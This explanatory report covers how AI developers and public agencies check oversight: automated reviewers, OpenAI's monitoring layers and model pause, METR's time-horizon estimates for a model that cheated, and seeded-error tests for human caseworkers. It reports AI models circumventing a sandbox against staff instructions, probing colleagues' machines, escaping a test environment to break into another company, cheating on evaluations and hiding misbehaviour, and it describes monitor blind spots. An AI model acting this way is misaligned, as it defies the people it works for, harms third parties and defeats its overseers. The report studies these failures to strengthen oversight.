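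Automatic review doesn't remove the need for people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably worse for anyone who already checks every action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model that hid its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a request that looked benign.

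Some evidence from ordinary use favours auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own modes, so differences in the work may explain part of the gap.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a better test. It attacked the classifier, let Anthropic strengthen it, and then tested it again with some attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on the unseen attacks, so Anthropic hadn't merely fixed the cases it knew about.

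### How OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had given some staff access to the model and was monitoring its use when it found that checking the model's actions one at a time had limits.

In one incident, staff told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit them to the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a way past it. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and kept trying after a security control blocked it. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody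 would approve the overall outcome.

Incidents like these led OpenAI to pause the model's internal use. The account gives no numerical threshold for the pause, so the decision seems to have rested on people's judgement of how serious the incidents were. The invented agency's suspension plan also allows for such judgement.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model had done. The most important change for oversight was a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

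This arrangement gives the decision to someone who wants the task finished and may dismiss alarms too readily. For a breach that could affect other people, the alert should also go to someone with no stake in the task.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. That rating is debatable in at least one case, where the model, without a good reason, used its user's account to connect to other machines and tried to reach some belonging to colleagues. OpenAI's write-up gives neither a catch rate nor a false alarm rate. The replay also used known incidents, so it is weaker evidence than Apollo's unseen attacks. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious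 circumvention of the safeguards. The company had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious, and kept adjusting them to interrupt people less.

By October 2026 OpenAI had a larger system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer looks for warning patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts false alarms there so that it misses less. Later layers examine the model's reasoning and actions, then reconstruct the sequence of events. A random 5% of the activity that the first layer does not flag also goes on for review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Like the agency's audit of unflagged decisions, this can reveal that the first layer is missing things, but a single missed incident has only a one-in-twenty chance of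 being sampled. For internal Codex use and the most advanced training runs, OpenAI skips the first layer and sends everything to the second.

In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet. The company's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

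OpenAI also replayed a worse incident from July, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This replay is weaker evidence than the September result because OpenAI ran it already knowing what had happened.

### Capability thresholds known to the people who apply them

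AI laboratories also set thresholds for a model's capabilities, whether or not it has done any harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. For each area, OpenAI describes how severe harm could occur and sets thresholds for when a model could meaningfully contribute to it. The higher of the two main levels is called Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a threshold until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

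The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold know where it is and what the consequences of crossing it would be. Under the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. None of these people can judge blind, because their own organisation published the threshold. It would also be hard to show that knowing the threshold biases them, because a laboratory assesses only a few major models a year.

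Laboratories can still blind parts of the work. Someone who decides whether a model cheated on a task doesn't need to know which model it was or how their decision would change the final score. Analysts can finish their code using an older model's results before they see the new one's. The final judgement would remain unblinded, but knowledge of the threshold would be less likely to have influenced the evidence behind it.

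### One model, three estimates

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed how much such choices can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

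Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test, or using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR (2026) reports a different result for each way of treating these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
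| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows why the estimates diverge. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if evaluators exclude the eight attempts where it cheated. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the horizon at 30%, within it at 70% and exactly on it at 50%.

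METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes data from the tasks on which the model cheated, and METR was left with no data for several informative long tasks.

A precise threshold is little help when the measurement is as uncertain as it is for Sol. With a threshold of 50 hours, Sol would be below the line by the standard method and above it by the other two. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, objects that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement depends on a fivefold acceleration "sustained for several months" without defining the terms precisely. It recommends halting when METR's time horizon passes two months, as assessed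 by an independent body. At 40 hours a week, two months is about 350 hours. The standard estimate for Sol is far below that, but the second estimate's confidence interval includes it, and the third estimate is known only to exceed 270 hours, so it could be on either side.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but the trend is least reliable for judging a model that breaks it, and such models are the most important ones for a safety threshold to catch.

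### Advance rules and outside evaluators

A laboratory can prevent some of this trouble by fixing its analysis rules before testing, as the agency does for its audits, so that nobody can choose the most convenient of three estimates. METR followed its standard method and also published the alternatives, which let readers see how much the estimate depended on the method.

A rule fixed in advance can still be wrong. A rule that works when models rarely cheat can mislead when they cheat often, and no rule can extend a set of tasks to lengths it doesn't measure reliably. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rules need to cover that wording too.

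The rules should also specify what happens when reasonable analyses disagree. A cautious laboratory could treat a threshold as crossed unless every reasonable analysis puts the model below it. Under that rule, Sol would have counted as crossing the proposed two-month threshold. This would probably have been a false alarm, since METR believed the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones. As with the agency's threshold, whether to accept such false alarms depends on how bad an unnecessary delay is compared with failing to intervene when needed.

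OpenAI applied a cautious standard in August 2026, when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. This standard requires less evidence for action than the one behind METR's judgement that Sol probably fell short of a different Critical threshold. A laboratory should choose between the two standards before testing, because a model that probably falls short of a threshold but might reach it would call for action under only the first.

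Companies can also change their thresholds. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision may well make the thresholds stricter, but a company that revises thresholds when its models are close to crossing them should publish how recent models would have fared under both versions.

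Outside evaluators can correct for a different weakness, because they don't lose sales when a release is late and may question assumptions that a company's own staff share. According to the forum critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the safety document for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. METR's work on Sol partly addressed that criticism, but METR, like OpenAI, knew the threshold, so its involvement didn't make the judgement blind.

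Evaluators also depend on the company for access. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual restrictions, and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. According to METR, both sides understood that this review was meant to check for confidential information, and it did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

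OpenAI's monitoring had detected Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. If a later model showed far less such behaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. The agency checks for missed cases by auditing unflagged claims. An outside evaluator would need deep access to a laboratory's internal systems to make a similar check, and an evaluation before release does not provide that access.

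In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on common thresholds, the first of which would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would avoid the dispute over cheating because it doesn't depend on whether an agent completed a task properly. But it is less directly related to harm than a test of hacking or research ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and that its values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI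 προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A common threshold based on perplexity would require at least a shared set of texts and a way for an outside evaluator to run the calculation.

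## Testing whether operators intervene when they should

The agency can test its operators the way METR can test a model, by using tasks whose answers the tester already knows. It needs these tests because routine review records, such as how often operators override the system and how long they take, don't show whether operators catch the system's mistakes.

### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that operators reverse. In a hypothetical example, two operators at different agencies each review 1,000 decisions and reverse 40, so both have an override rate of 4%.

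| | Careful operator, good system | Careless operator, bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among the 1,000 | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions reversed | 36 | 32 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 4 | 8 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 16% |

A manager can tell them apart only by knowing how many of the decisions were wrong and which of those the operator reversed. Even without the second figure, the number of wrong decisions and the override rate together give a minimum for the operator's mistakes. In the benefits agency's flagged queue, 138 of 793 decisions are wrong, so a 4% override rate would mean about 32 reversals and at least 106 missed errors. In a random sample of all the system's decisions, where 2% are wrong, the same rate would mean that at least half of the reversals were mistakes.

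An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool but questions whether the officers were judging for themselves. The 95% figure alone doesn't show whether they intervened when they should have, because that depends on how often the algorithm was wrong. The officers might have corrected every error if it was wrong in 5% of cases, but they missed at least two thirds of the errors if it was wrong in 15%.

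A high override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the system may be deficient or operators may distrust a sound one. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, treats a system that needs frequent intervention as too deficient to put into production. It recommends tracking override frequency together with the error detection rate, which distinguishes the two cases.

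To estimate that rate, the agency needs experienced staff to decide a sample of the reviewed claims again without seeing the operators' decisions. Its audits of unflagged decisions don't help, since no operator read those files. The EDPS suggests sampling 10% of decision logs, as an example, and wants samples to include different outcomes. At the agency, 10% of a week's flagged files is 79, with about 14 errors among them. If operators had caught 11 of the 14, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The agency would need to combine several weeks of samples before drawing any conclusion.

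### Ability and readiness to object

An operator can miss errors because she doesn't recognise them or because she wants stronger evidence before she objects. The share of errors she catches doesn't distinguish the two, but the agency can do so if it also knows what share of correct decisions she reverses. The measure is the sensitivity, d′, from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct decisions reversed)

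Here z converts a share into standard units, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Three invented operators show why both shares matter:

| Operator | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12% | 2.0 |
| B | 60% | 4% | 2.0 |
| C | 60% | 12% | 1.4 |

A and B are equally good at telling wrong decisions from correct ones, but B needs more evidence before she reverses a decision. Training B to read wage records would probably achieve little. She needs a clearer rule on when to override, or an assurance that nobody will punish her for it. C catches as many errors as B but reverses three times as many correct decisions, so C, unlike B, has trouble recognising errors. If she were encouraged to object more often, she would catch more errors but also reverse more correct decisions.

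Which of the two the agency should prefer depends, as before, on how much harm a wrongful reversal does.

### Review times

The EDPS checklist also recommends measuring operators' average reaction time. Like an override rate, an average review time doesn't show how carefully operators reviewed the files. A two-minute review could come from an expert who went straight to the relevant document or from someone who approved the decision without reading the file, and a ten-minute review could reflect careful reading or a phone call taken while the file was open.

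Averages also don't show how operators divide their time between files. One operator might spend ten minutes on each of ten files, while another spends two minutes each on eight files and 42 minutes each on the other two. Both average ten minutes per file. The second may have sensibly saved her effort for the hard cases, or she may have skimmed eight files and got stuck on two. The agency can find out only by comparing her times with the outcomes, separately for wrong and correct decisions.

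Very short decision times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can compare six months of wage records with six months of bank statements in 20 seconds, so a decision made that quickly is good evidence that the operator didn't compare them. Taking longer isn't evidence that the operator made the comparison, and even operators who make a real effort can get the answer wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants' research made them more confident in wrong answers.

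### How to seed errors

Checking a sample of real files is slow because the agency has to find the errors before it can count the misses. With seeded errors, known wrong outputs that it inserts on purpose, it has the answers from the start. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the mistakes. The agency collects errors that appeals and audits have confirmed, such as a payroll mistake counted as income, and picks the kinds that do the most harm.
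2. Build the files. Staff invent a claimant, write the wage records, statements and letters, and attach a wrong decision with a realistic risk score. They also write files with correct decisions, so that the test can measure wrongful reversals.
3. Check the files. Two experienced colleagues decide each claim separately. If they disagree, or can't find the error in the documents, the agency discards the file.
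4. Place the files at random. If every position in the queue has the same small chance of holding a test file, an operator who has just met one can't infer anything about the next.
5. Block the consequences. Software that operators can't see marks the files, stops any letter or payment, and keeps the results out of the agency's statistics and the system's training data.
6. Record the response. The agency notes what the operator decided, how long she took and what reason she gave. A reversal for the wrong reason should count separately, since she may have been guessing.
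7. Discuss the result with her, and look for causes beyond her control. If most operators miss the same error, the fault may lie with the screen.

Suppose the agency adds 20 wrong and 20 correct test files a week. Reviewing them takes under seven hours, about 5% more work. Operators should know that test files exist, but not which files are tests.

Airport-style baggage screening offers a working model. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes in its earlier briefing, adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn immediately whether they found or missed each one. Because this feedback also trains them, their later results partly measure what they learned from earlier tests.

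Seeded errors cover only mistakes that somebody has already thought of. Operators might catch 85% of them and still miss a new kind of error, such as the holiday pay that the system counted twice. The agency should keep checking some real files. If operators catch 85% of seeded errors but only 60% of the real ones that auditors find, the test files are too easy.

### Live work or a test environment

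European authorities give different advice on where to seed errors. In its self-assessment checklist for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that testers regularly insert anomalies, called "red team" injections, whenever they can do so without harming operators' performance or affecting individuals. It wants organisations to record how accurately and quickly operators respond each time.

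Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is more restrictive. Its guide to human oversight under the AI Act suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which makes the system deliberately produce some wrong outputs. Deployers would use it before launch and for training, but only in test environments, because in production it could lead to a real error. In the guide's example, a system that grants aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and supply the right range, which is a harder test than only having to object.

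AESIA's worry is reasonable for the mode it describes. If the benefits system deliberately issued a wrong refusal to test the operator, and the operator missed it, a real claimant could lose his income. Invented claimants have no income to lose, so the benefits agency could put their files into the live queue with little risk to individuals. Read literally, the guide would still keep those files out of production, but neither the guide nor the EDPS checklist is legally binding.

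A live test also shows what operators do on an ordinary day, whereas a test environment shows what they can do when they try, because they know they are being watched. AESIA allows forced errors at any time in an environment with data and cases like those in production, but an operator who has left her normal queue to work there will still know she is being tested.

Live seeding may also make operators more suspicious of real decisions, because they expect some files to be invented. They might then overturn more correct decisions, which would breach the EDPS's condition about operators' performance. The agency should measure wrongful reversals for a few weeks before it starts seeding and compare them with the rate afterwards. It could use AESIA's approach to decide whether a new operator is ready, then add invented files to her live work to check whether she stays attentive.

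### When real errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The EDPS similarly says that human overseers become less vigilant when a system seldom fails.

Part of the effect can be rational. Consider an ideal operator with a sensitivity of 2, for whom a wrongful reversal is as bad as a missed error. Her best strategy catches 46% of the errors when one decision in ten is wrong, but only 10% when one in a hundred is wrong. She recognises errors equally well in both cases, but at the lower error rate she needs much stronger evidence to object, because most files that look suspicious are correct. If a missed error were ten times as bad as a wrongful reversal, she should still catch 44% at the lower rate. An agency that considers missed errors worse than wrongful reversals therefore has to tell its operators.

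Seeding can hide this decline by making errors more common. Three of the week's 300 housing-payment decisions are wrong. If the agency added 30 seeded errors, 10% of the decisions would be wrong instead of 1%. Suppose an operator catches 80% of errors at the higher rate and 60% at the lower one. She would score 80% on the test, so the agency would expect her to miss about 31 real housing errors a year. Without the seeding, she would miss about 62.

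The 80% figure is accurate as long as the seeding continues, because the extra errors also keep her more alert to the real ones. It becomes misleading if the agency tests for a month and then stops, or tests her in a separate environment full of errors. An agency that seeds heavily to keep people attentive should plan to do so permanently.

The problem is much smaller in the flagged queue, where adding 20 wrong and 20 correct files to the 793 raises the share of wrong decisions only from 17% to 19%.

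For housing payments, the agency could stay closer to the natural error rate by adding three seeded errors a week. That would double the share of wrong decisions to about 2%, but collecting 300 results would take almost two years.

### A trial of visible, blind and delayed thresholds

The earlier comparison of visible, blind and delayed thresholds used invented rates. A randomised trial could replace them with measured ones. The EDPS also wants auditors to assess whether operators do better when they judge a case before seeing the system's output.

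The agency needs only about four full-time operators for its 793 flagged files, so each should use all three displays. In one week an operator sees the score and threshold from the start, in another she sees neither, and in a third she sees them after recording a blind judgement. The agency randomizes the order for each operator and repeats the cycle. Each test file goes to different operators under different displays, so that no display gets the easier files. Whoever marks the results shouldn't know which display was used.

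Operators can't forget a threshold once they have seen it, so the agency should tell everyone beforehand that it is 65 and vary only whether the screen shows it alongside the file's score. This trial would not measure how operators behave when they have never known the threshold, and the agency would need new staff to test that.

With delayed disclosure, the agency should compare each first judgement with the final one to see what the score changed. It should also compare the first judgements with those from the blind weeks. If the first judgements are worse, operators may be putting in less effort because they know the score is coming.

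Before starting, the agency has to decide how small a difference it wants to detect. Suppose operators catch 70% of errors with one display and 80% with another. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of seeded errors for each display is then

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)²,

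or about 293. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power, and 0.75 is the average of the two rates.

Testing three displays would require 879 seeded errors. At 20 a week, the trial would take 44 weeks. At 60 a week, with an equal number of correct test files, it would take 15 weeks, but about 22% of the decisions in the queue would be wrong instead of 17%.

Detecting smaller differences requires far more data. Distinguishing a 70% catch rate from a 75% one takes about 1,250 seeded errors per display. In the previous invented comparison, operators caught 80% of errors with a visible threshold and 78% with a delayed one, and distinguishing those rates would take about 6,500 seeded errors per display. The agency would do better to compare wrongful reversals, where the gap was larger. It needs only about 180 correct files per display to distinguish the 12% rate with a visible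 threshold from the 4% rate with a blind display.

If the trial reproduced those invented figures, sensitivity, which is calculated from both rates, would be about 2.0 with the visible threshold and 2.3 in the other two conditions. Operators who saw the threshold would catch the most errors because they objected more readily, despite being slightly worse at telling wrong decisions from correct ones.

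### Repeated measurements on a few operators

The figure of 293 holds only if the results are independent. Results from the same operator usually aren't, because careful operators tend to catch more errors than careless ones.

Suppose the agency had given each operator only one display. Let m be the number of seeded errors each operator reviews and ρ the correlation between results from the same operator. The n results for a display are then worth only

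n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but operators' true rates would have to vary by about ten percentage points (one standard deviation) around 75% to produce it, which is quite possible. With five operators per display and 293 seeded errors, each operator reviews about 59, and the results are worth only about 75 independent ones.

More files won't solve this. At that correlation, five operators can never provide more information than 100 independent results, however many errors each of them reviews. The agency would need more people:

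| Operators per display | Seeded errors per operator | Total per display |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 795 | 11,930 |
| 20 | 52 | 1,040 |
| 30 | 18 | 545 |
| 50 | 8 | 395 |

This is why a small agency should have each operator use every display. Each operator's general ability then affects all three conditions and largely cancels out of the comparison. But one operator might ignore the score while another follows it closely, and four people can't show how the next recruit will respond. Several agencies with the same system could run the trial together to find out.

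### Targets for operators

Once the agency can measure its operators, managers may want to set them targets. An operator could meet a target for the override rate without reading any decisions. If a manager expected operators to reverse about 17% of flagged decisions because 17% of them are wrong, an operator could meet that target by reversing 138 of the 793 decisions at random. She would correct about 24 errors and overturn about 114 correct decisions.

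Robodebt shows how pressure for volume can pass down an organisation. Karen Harfield, a former general manager at the Department of Human Services, told the Royal Commission that senior staff resisted overhauling the scheme because government budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022).

The evidence about individual quotas is weaker. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* reports compliance staff's claims that they had to finalise three cases a day and 15 a week, and that managers publicly shamed them if they fell short. The whistleblowers said the pressure led staff to cut corners and make mistakes. The department denied requiring a set number of reviews and said that figures on an office whiteboard were not debt targets. Even without a formal quota, a visible tally of closed cases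 could have a similar effect if staff believed that managers judged them by it.

Organizations can partly remedy this by asking operators about problems that no target measures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and constructive processes for managers to respond. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. An outside body would have less reason than a manager with a budget target to be satisfied with a high number of closed cases.

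### Whether operators should know how the agency judges them

Suppose the agency decides to retrain any operator who catches fewer than 70% of seeded errors. If operators know this threshold, the easiest way to meet it may be to object more often. Operator B from the earlier table catches 60% of errors and reverses 4% of correct decisions. With the same ability, she could reach 70% by objecting on weaker evidence, but would then reverse about 7% of correct decisions. Across the whole flagged queue, she would correct about 14 more errors each week and overturn about 19 more correct decisions. This is an improvement if a wrongful reversal is weighted at 10 and a missed error at 50, but makes things worse if both are weighted at 50.

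Keeping the threshold secret would be a poor solution. Operators would guess at what managers wanted, much as the Polish employment advisors did when they avoided overrides for fear of punishment. They also couldn't contest an unfair standard. The problem in the example is that the agency judges B on only one of her two rates. If it tells her that it also counts wrongful reversals, and how heavily, she can improve her score only by making better decisions. The agency should keep secret only which files are tests and when they appear.

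Individual operators should also not be judged too quickly. With 20 seeded errors a week and four operators, each operator meets about 20 in four weeks. An operator who catches 80% of errors in the long run would still fall below 70% in about 9% of these four-week periods, or roughly once a year. One who catches 60% in the long run would reach 70% in about a quarter of them. Results over six months are much more reliable, and a single bad month should lead to a conversation. The EDPS also wants failures to trigger a review of the whole oversight system instead of a search for a scapegoat.

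### Checklists and empirical tests

Regulators face a larger version of the agency's problem, because they have to decide whether oversight is effective at many organisations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to verify that the operator has been told about automation bias, has had training, and has a stop button. At the other, researchers observe operators at work and measure whether they notice errors and override the right outputs.

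Checklists are cheap and any auditor can apply them, but an organisation can satisfy every item while its operators miss most errors. Checklists can also grow without end, because there is no obvious point at which to stop specifying skills, training or shift lengths. Empirical tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need people trained in experimental methods, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues also point out that for some kinds of failure, there is no agreed right answer. Fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so a tester can't easily seed a decision that everyone would recognise as unfair.

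Their position paper contains no data on how well either method works. It suggests combining them, for instance by adding an empirical test when the checklist result is unclear. That trigger seems too narrow, because the most worrying organisation is one whose checklist looks perfect. The careless operator with the 4% override rate may well be trained and have a working stop button. It would be safer to use the checklist first to find obvious gaps, such as an operator with no authority to override, and to require a test wherever a missed error could do serious harm.

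The EDPS checklist is already partly a combination, since several of its items call for measurements, but it sets no pass mark. An institution that records its operators' responses to injected errors can tick the item whether they caught 90% or 10%, and the EDPS warns that the checklist isn't a formal compliance test. AESIA's documentation list has a similar gap. It calls for manuals that describe the forced error mode, but not for results from using it.

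A test can be smaller than the trial of three displays, which has to be large to detect a difference of ten points. A basic check with 50 seeded errors takes operators a little over eight hours. If they caught 40, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 67% and 89%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish them from a team that misses half of all errors. Small organisations, which Langer and colleagues expect to struggle most with unclear standards, could share a set of test files.

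Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. The agency can guard against this by writing down its minimum detection rate and maximum rate of wrongful reversals before the test. The paper leaves open how often to repeat such tests, and whether every system update or change of staff should require a new one. The agency has good reason to retest after an update that changes the kinds of mistake its system makes, because operators who learned to spot payroll errors may not recognise the new ones.
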